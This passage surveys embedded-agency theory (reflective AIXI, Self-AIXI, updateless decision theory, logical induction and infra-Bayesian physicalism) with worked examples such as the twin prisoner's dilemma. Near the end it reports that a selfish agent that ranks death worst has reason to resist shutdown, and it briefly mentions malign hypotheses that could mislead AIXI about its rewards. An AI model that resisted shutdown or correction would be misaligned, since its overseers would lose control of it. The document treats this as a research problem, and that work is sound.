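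Most of the later work tries to restore realizability. AIXI's hypotheses leave out AIXI itself, so they also leave out any world containing a second AIXI. Adding the missing agent does not solve this, because it leads to a circular problem that Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If we add agent 1's policy to agent 2's hypotheses, agent 2's beliefs change, and so does its best policy. That new policy may be missing from agent 1's hypotheses, and adding it there changes agent 1's policy. A solution needs a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents using it.

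Reflective oracles make such a class possible. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number $q$, and answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above $q$. The program may query the same oracle without contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $q$. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

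In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used a reflective oracle to build a version of AIXI that is no harder to compute than its own hypotheses, so its environment can contain other agents like itself. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later found a limit-computable reflective oracle, which makes the agent limit-computable as well. For ordinary AIXI, researchers have shown limit-computability only for versions that may choose slightly suboptimal actions. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. They add that its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement.

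### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI still treats its actions as given from outside. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is also uncertain about which policy it is running. It learns to predict its own behaviour, and at each step it takes the action that looks best if it then behaves as predicted. Catt and colleagues proved that it converges to AIXI under certain assumptions. Wyeth objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) that one of these assumptions more or less contains the conclusion. He illustrates the problem with an example from Appel, IBP's co-author. An agent on an island wants to reach another island and swims very well, but it is not certain that, once in the water, it would swim rather than let itself drown. It may therefore never jump in and never learn that it would have swum.

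Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analysed in April 2025, instead uses a single Solomonoff predictor for the whole sequence of actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). They considered almost the simplest possible environment, in which each percept is one bit that copies the agent's last action, and proved that for some sequences of actions the predictor never settles on this rule. Any such sequence must be uncomputable, and the proof treats the actions as if an adversary chose them. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

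Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy. The probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. They think a similar result is unlikely for environments with chance events, but this is still an open problem.

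In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth removes the difficulty by giving the joint predictor a reflective oracle, so that the agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour. The design is called action evidential decision theory with respect to reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, or AEDT with rOSI. It is "evidential" because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the world. Wyeth tests it on a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. The new agent predicts its future actions and can learn that it loses control there. Wyeth shows that its estimates become accurate if the interference always leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring.

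Wyeth's main theorem was also meant to show that an agent confident it will keep choosing in this way is close to optimal. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Universes and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The most developed theory of this kind is that of Meulemans and colleagues, a team mostly at Google that includes Hutter. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the agent updates on both. After a history $h$, choosing an action $a$ changes the weight of each universe to

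$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = \frac{w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)}{\sum_{\lambda'} w(\lambda' \mid h)\,\lambda'(a \mid h)}$$

When the agent conditions on an action, universes in which it was likely to take that action gain weight, and the rest lose weight. The agent then uses the new weights to predict its next percept. Its action can therefore be evidence about things the action does not cause, including what other agents will do.

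In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A standard agent holds its copy's move fixed and defects, because that earns 1 more whatever the copy does. An agent that treats its action as evidence gives some probability $p$ to the copy making the same move. For this agent, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$, so it cooperates if $p$ is above 0.75. If it has conclusive proof that the other player is a copy, $p$ is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

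A preference for simple hypotheses encourages such beliefs. A description of a universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit program has to include the program only once, while two unrelated programs of that length would take 2,000 bits. Meulemans and colleagues proved that under Solomonoff's prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They also showed that if a prior treats the policy and environment as independent, the agent behaves exactly like a Cartesian one.

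In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, then with probability 1 its predictions of the whole future approach the true probabilities. The condition is demanding because the true universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on the prior. They met it in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. Wyeth (2025), in a forum discussion of the paper, places this inductor halfway between his own predictor and logical induction. Meulemans and colleagues also proved that in repeated games, such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best by its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about moves that nobody makes, so cooperation is possible but not assured.

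### What enlarging the class leaves unsolved

The AIXI variants add hypotheses until the true world is among them, while IBP does not require this and uses sets of distributions to describe only part of the world. Kosoy has argued that an agent inside the universe needs such partial descriptions, since it cannot hold a full description of something larger than itself. Reflective AIXI is a counterexample to this argument in its general form. It can be part of a world that is among its hypotheses, because agent and world are equally hard to compute. But reflective AIXI requires unlimited computation, and Kosoy's argument still applies to any agent that a physical computer could run.

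Wyeth accepts that limit and no longer believes that AIXI's theory can directly address agents with bounded computing power. He finds infra-Bayesianism more promising the more he looks into it. IBP has not solved the problem of bounded computing power either, since Kosoy and Appel left for later work the question of how much computation the bridge transform requires.

Realizability is separate from the four complaints. How those complaints apply to the newer agents is inferred here from the agents' definitions. A universe in the theory of Meulemans and colleagues still outputs the history of one chosen agent, so a hypothesis built from the laws of physics still needs a rule for finding that agent and reading off its percepts. The rule may be simpler than AIXI's because the universe produces the actions itself, so the hypothesis can read them off too instead of feeding them into the physics.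 Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI lack this advantage because their environments still take actions as input.

The towel remains a problem for all of them. "Every pixel is black" is still a short description, and a program can attach strange consequences to it with little added length. The objection about existence also still applies, because each universe describes an agent that is already there, and the number of its copies plays no separate role. As the twin prisoner's dilemma shows, these agents do learn something about the world from being the kind of agent they are, but they learn it from their actions, not from the fact that they exist.

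Simulation hypotheses keep their advantage wherever bridge rules differ in length. A larger hypothesis class may make this worse, because it includes simulators as capable as the agent. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth (2026) acknowledges that a malign hypothesis with too much prior weight could give AIXI a lasting false belief about where its rewards come from. He considers it a strength of the theory that this danger can be described within it.

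IBP therefore has an answer, at least in outline, to all four complaints, while the AIXI variants mostly do not. Unlike IBP, the variants have a proof that the agent learns which universe it is in. That proof is limited, though, because an agent can predict accurately along the path it takes and still fail to try the right actions, as the island example shows.

Wyeth also questions how much the objections from embeddedness matter in practice. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, he argues that they may be less relevant if AI advances fairly gradually, with systems improving themselves by speeding up software engineering rather than by rewriting their own minds. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), he puts about 65% on "confused" being the wrong word for the state of the field, and sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of bounded agents. One commenter replied that any such theory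 should yield the theory of unbounded agents as a limiting case, but Wyeth answered that this does not show that a clean theory exists. He thinks most researchers should work on narrower questions that bear on safety, but that Kosoy and Appel should continue with the general problem because they are very good at attacking it. *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026), which introduces a safety lab built around AIXI, still lists among its open problems how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

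## Updateless decision theory, logical induction and reasoning about one's own program

An IBP agent looks for its own source code in the universe and then chooses what that code will do. Wei Dai had already described agents in much the same way in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced updateless decision theory (UDT).

### Choosing the output of a program

Dai's agent is a program $S$ that receives an input $X$, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output $Y$. The physical universe is a larger program that calls $S$ somewhere. If $S$ returns $Y$ on input $X$, every program that calls $S$ on $X$ gets $Y$, and so does any program that calls a logically equivalent copy. Choosing an output therefore affects how all these programs run. The agent doesn't know which program the universe is, so it has a utility function $U$ over the combined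 execution histories $E$ of all the programs it cares about. It returns

$$Y^{*} = \arg\max_{Y} \sum_{E} P_Y(E)\, U(E)$$

where $P_Y(E)$ is the probability that the programs run as $E$ describes if $S$ returns $Y$ on $X$. The agent never updates its probabilities on $X$. It can simply ignore any program that its answer to $X$ does not affect.

A later version of the theory chooses a whole policy at once. The agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, picks the best mapping, and uses it to look up its answer when an input arrives (McAllister, 2011, *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*). The agent judges which mapping is best by its prior beliefs, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea.

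The standard argument for UDT is a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for \$100. On heads it gives you \$10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails and Omega is asking. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss the policy of paying was worth

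$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

and the policy of refusing was worth 0. A UDT agent pays. The two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, endorse paying if you ask them beforehand and refuse when the moment comes. An agent that follows either has a reason to rewrite itself before the coin lands.

The example does not depend on a superhuman predictor. Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game in *Embedded Agency*. Alice draws a high or low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents every time. A player who decides only after seeing a low card will show it, and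 so cannot keep Bob from knowing when her card is high.

### What UDT leaves open

Whether UDT recommends paying Omega depends on the prior. One of Nesov's commenters imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the prior gives probability $p$ to meeting No-mega and $1-p$ to playing Omega's game. Paying is then worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is better only if $p$ is below about 0.33. A UDT agent with a higher $p$ would refuse even when it knows it is facing Omega. Dai's post does not specify which prior to use. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas an embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities.

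It is also unclear what it means to suppose that one's program returns something other than its actual output. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that knows its own code and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten. The agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten.

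Let $P$ be the statement that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0. If $P$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. Taking the five would then yield 5, and "if I take the ten, I get 0" would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its first half is false. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and this implication can be proved in the agent's logic. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this implication about its own proofs can also prove $P$. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds a proof of $P$ and takes the five.

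IBP avoids this by giving the agent Knightian uncertainty about what its own code returns. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the agent evaluates an action by keeping only the members of its set of beliefs in which the code returns that action. The agent needs this uncertainty because if a hypothesis fixed the action, the only member left when evaluating any other action would be the one with zero weight. That member's expected loss is 0, so the agent would rate the impossible action as perfect.

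In an online exchange with Kosoy, Demski objected that an infra-Bayesian agent does not "respect logic", meaning that it need not be certain of things that have short proofs. Demski did not call this a defect and could not name a decision the agent would get wrong, but complained that an agent may avoid the five-dollar trap without showing how a logical reasoner should avoid it.

### False memories

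IBP is also updateless, since the agent fixes its policy in advance. But Kosoy and Appel reject how UDT evaluates a policy, which is by supposing that the agent's code follows it on every input. This makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that someone has started with false memories. Kosoy and Appel argue that this rules out any guarantee of learning, because an agent must trust its memory to learn.

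Let $G_y(h)$ be the action that the agent's code returns on history $h$ in computational universe $y$. The "naive" counterfactual for a policy $\pi$ requires $G_y(h) = \pi(h)$ for every $h$. The "fair" counterfactual, which Kosoy and Appel prefer, requires this only when $h$ is a real memory. A memory is real if the universe ran the code at every earlier point in $h$ and the code returned the action that $h$ records there. In terms of manifest facts, each earlier action must be the same in every member of $\alpha$. Any program results in $h$ must also agree with $y$, so the agent is not responsible for what it does when its computer has malfunctioned.

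Suppose a robot remembers on Wednesday that it used a charging socket on Monday and Tuesday and that it worked both times. Two hypotheses are equally likely:

- The socket is good and the memory is true. Avoiding the socket on Wednesday costs the robot 1.
- The socket failed on Monday. A prankster has since started a copy of the robot's code with the false memory already in place, and if the copy uses the socket it will do damage worth 10. Nobody ever ran the code on the Tuesday input, "it worked on Monday".

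| Wednesday policy | Loss if socket is good | Loss with prankster, naive | Loss with prankster, fair | Average, naive | Average, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the socket | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Avoid it | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Under the naive rule, the robot's policy also controls the copy, so the robot avoids the socket and its two days of testing are wasted. Under the fair rule, the missing Tuesday step means the prankster's memory is not real, and the policy does not determine what the copy does. In the worst case, the copy uses the socket whichever policy the robot is considering, so the damage no longer affects the comparison between policies and the robot acts on what it learned.

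The protection would fail if the prankster had also run the code on the Tuesday input and the copy had used the socket, because the definition would then count the memory as real. Kosoy and Appel call the fair rule tentative because their only result in its favour is that a policy's evaluation does not depend on what it would do after remembering an action it would never have taken. They hope that regret bounds will eventually confirm the definition.

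Simulations cause trouble for selfish agents in particular. Suppose Omega's coin lands heads, and it makes its prediction by running the agent's code on the input "tails, please pay". Because the universe has run the code on that input, a selfish IBP agent counts as having experienced the request and can incur the associated loss. This is why Kosoy and Appel's translation from Cartesian problems fails for some problems with predictors. Infra-Bayesianism without the physicalist part already handles many such problems. Kosoy told AXRP that it behaves more or less like functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, in these cases.

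Kosoy and Appel suggested two repairs but worked out neither. One is to give the agent an unselfish loss function that counts only copies outside simulations. The other relies on the monotonicity principle. If Omega stops each simulation once it has its answer, the simulated copy is not the best-off one, so its loss does not count. This argument does not work in Ogren's version of IBP, which drops the principle.

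### Prices for mathematical statements

UDT also needs the probabilities $P_Y$, which concern what programs would do, and a limited agent cannot work these out exactly. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would supply them and left its design as an open problem. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) came closest to solving this problem. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The statements include claims about the outputs of long-running programs and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

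Logical induction is modelled on a stock market in which a share in a sentence is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a probability of 50% on a given day means that anyone may buy or sell shares at 50 cents that day. A market is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time makes unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

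Suppose a simple rule generates an endless series of sentences, each of which is eventually proved, and the market keeps pricing them at 50 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect \$1 and buy the next. It would never risk more than 50 cents, and its profits would grow without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the market must eventually price these sentences near \$1 before they are proved.

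*A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) restates the construction in a more general form. If a trader's orders change continuously with prices, there are always prices at which the orders cannot be worth more than they cost, whatever the outcome. The algorithm combines all the traders into one firm, gives each trader a budget and scales back that trader's orders before they can lose more than the budget. Every day it sets prices at which the firm cannot gain. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, because the budgets limit the other traders' losses. Kosoy generalised the theory to describe reasoning with incomplete models, which later became the purpose of infra-Bayesianism.

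Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's beliefs become consistent in the limit. For example, if one statement implies another, the limiting probability of the first is no higher than that of the second. A logical inductor also learns to give more weight to its future beliefs than to its present ones. But the logical induction criterion does not limit how long any particular probability can take to become accurate. It also covers only beliefs, so an agent needs a separate decision rule to choose its actions.

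UDT is hard to combine with logical induction. It judges policies by the agent's prior, which here would be the logical inductor's earliest prices, and those reflect almost no reasoning. An agent that always deferred to them would ignore most of the mathematics it later worked out. *Embedded Agency* calls the problem of combining the two "logical updatelessness" and lists it as open.

### A program nobody has run

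A logical inductor can assign a probability to the output of a program that nobody has run and on which nothing physical depends. If the program outputs 0 or 1, the inductor might give 1 a probability of 0.5, then revise this as it computes for longer. An IBP agent that knows nothing about the output allows every probability from 0 to 1. It cannot simply use the inductor's probability, because the bridge transform treats a program as running if the agent has an exact probability for its output.

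Intermediate cases behave in an intermediate way. Suppose the agent believes that the probability of output 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Let $w$ be the weight on the program not running, and let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the weights on it running with output 0 or 1, so that $w + a_0 + a_1 = 1$. The rewriting condition lets us change every unrealized output to 1, or every one to 0, and the result must still be something the agent's belief allows:

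$$a_1 + w \le 0.7, \qquad a_0 + w \le 0.7$$

Adding these gives $1 + w \le 1.4$, so the program fails to run with probability at most 0.4, which is the width of the interval. This maximum shrinks as the agent's belief about the output becomes more precise.

This makes manifest facts look subjective, because a fact about a program's output is manifest under any hypothesis that implies it, and a hypothesis is only what one agent believes. Kosoy and Appel raise this objection and reply that an agent that has learned the hypothesis is part of the universe, so the fact is now recorded in the universe's physical state, inside the agent. A different agent that knows the first one is a rational physicalist must agree that the fact would be manifest if the first agent learned the hypothesis. They conclude only that manifest facts are "possibly" objective in some sense, and they would like theorems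 showing when two physicalist agents must agree.

The reply is plausible when an agent knows the output. It is less plausible when the agent assigns probability 0.5 to each value, since nothing in its memory then depends on whether the output is 0 or 1. The question matters in practice because an IBP agent's loss depends on manifest facts. A person and an AI with the same loss function could still want different things if they disagreed about which programs were running.

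### Demski and Kosoy on learning from a computer

Kosoy's alternative to logical induction is "Turing reinforcement learning", in which an infra-Bayesian agent has a computer and can run programs on it. IBP started from this setup and kept its joint beliefs about programs and the world. Kosoy said on AXRP that the progress on logical uncertainty also comes from this setup, and that physicalism applies that progress without adding to it.

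In an exchange with Kosoy, Demski doubted that Turing reinforcement learning captures everything logical induction does. People sometimes sleep on a question and wake with a firmer opinion, without being able to name any new evidence. Demski thinks such changes can be rational. Logical induction permits them because it requires only that no trader can exploit the beliefs, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent still follows a fixed rule for updating on evidence. Kosoy answered that the new evidence comes from computations, so the agent's beliefs about the physical world appear to change for no reason to someone who sees only those beliefs. Demski accepted this description but wanted a theory of rational belief change that does not need to specify the hidden evidence.

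Kosoy also asked why an agent should care about losing money to traders who could never trade with it. In Kosoy's view, standards for beliefs should follow from what helps an agent achieve its goals. Demski conceded this was a weakness of the market picture, but said arguments from exploitation had produced too many appealing results to dismiss.

Demski and Kosoy also disagreed about goals that no finite experience can show to have failed. An example is wanting only that someone eventually presses a certain button, with no deadline. Demski argued that an agent choosing actions by a logical inductor's expectations would eventually press the button. Kosoy was sceptical that rational agents need such goals and wanted to see a theorem.

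Demski then asked whether a Turing reinforcement learner could imitate any reasoner of the more flexible sort by running it as a program and observing its conclusions. Kosoy was "pretty sure" that it could, but said that treating whole reasoners as black boxes would make learning slow and require a lot of computation. If Kosoy is right, Turing reinforcement learning can replace logical induction in principle, but neither Demski nor Kosoy offered a proof.

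Demski suspects that a broader theory contains both infra-Bayesianism and logical induction, perhaps a market with separate buying and selling prices. For example, an agent that puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7 would buy a bet that pays \$1 on heads for up to 40 cents and sell one for no less than 70 cents. Kosoy said that a theory with all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and a wider range of goals would be convincing, but that logical induction is not that theory. Demski agreed that logical induction on its own is not.

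### Self-improvement, delegation and subsystems

Kosoy makes weaker claims for physicalism on the remaining problems in *Embedded Agency*. Kosoy told AXRP that research on self-improvement can begin with Turing reinforcement learning, because an agent that can reason about computations can already reason about building a cleverer agent. Kosoy had no good solution to open-source game theory, in which players can read each other's code, but expected one to come from studying several Cartesian agents together.

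Physicalism becomes important when a decision depends on the prior. In Kosoy's example, two agents live in universes that cannot communicate. One likes apples but its universe is better for growing bananas, while the other likes bananas but its universe is better for growing apples. Each could grow the fruit the other likes, provided that each values fruit in a universe it will never see. To decide whether this bargain is worthwhile, an agent has to judge how likely the other is to exist, which requires a view of the world that does not start from its own observations.

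IBP's main advantage for delegation is that its loss functions all have the same domain, so a user and an AI can share a loss function. Kosoy later devised PreDCA, an alignment protocol that depends on IBP, and described it as an informal demonstration of the theory's potential. Even with a common domain, the AI has to find out what the user's loss function is. Löb's theorem also makes it difficult for an agent to trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow, and a common domain does not solve this problem.

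Demski and Garrabrant also want a successor to accept correction, which the 2021 theory may make harder. Kosoy and Appel note that if death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, the agent has a reason to resist being shut down. Ogren's version does not require the agent to rank death as the worst outcome, but it does not make the agent accept correction either.

Nobody appears to have applied IBP to subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant warn that any search through a rich enough space, including induction, may find something that is itself an optimizer. IBP's answer to acausal attacks is relevant to hostile optimizers inside an agent's hypotheses, but IBP has no comparable remedy for an agent that creates one while searching for a plan.
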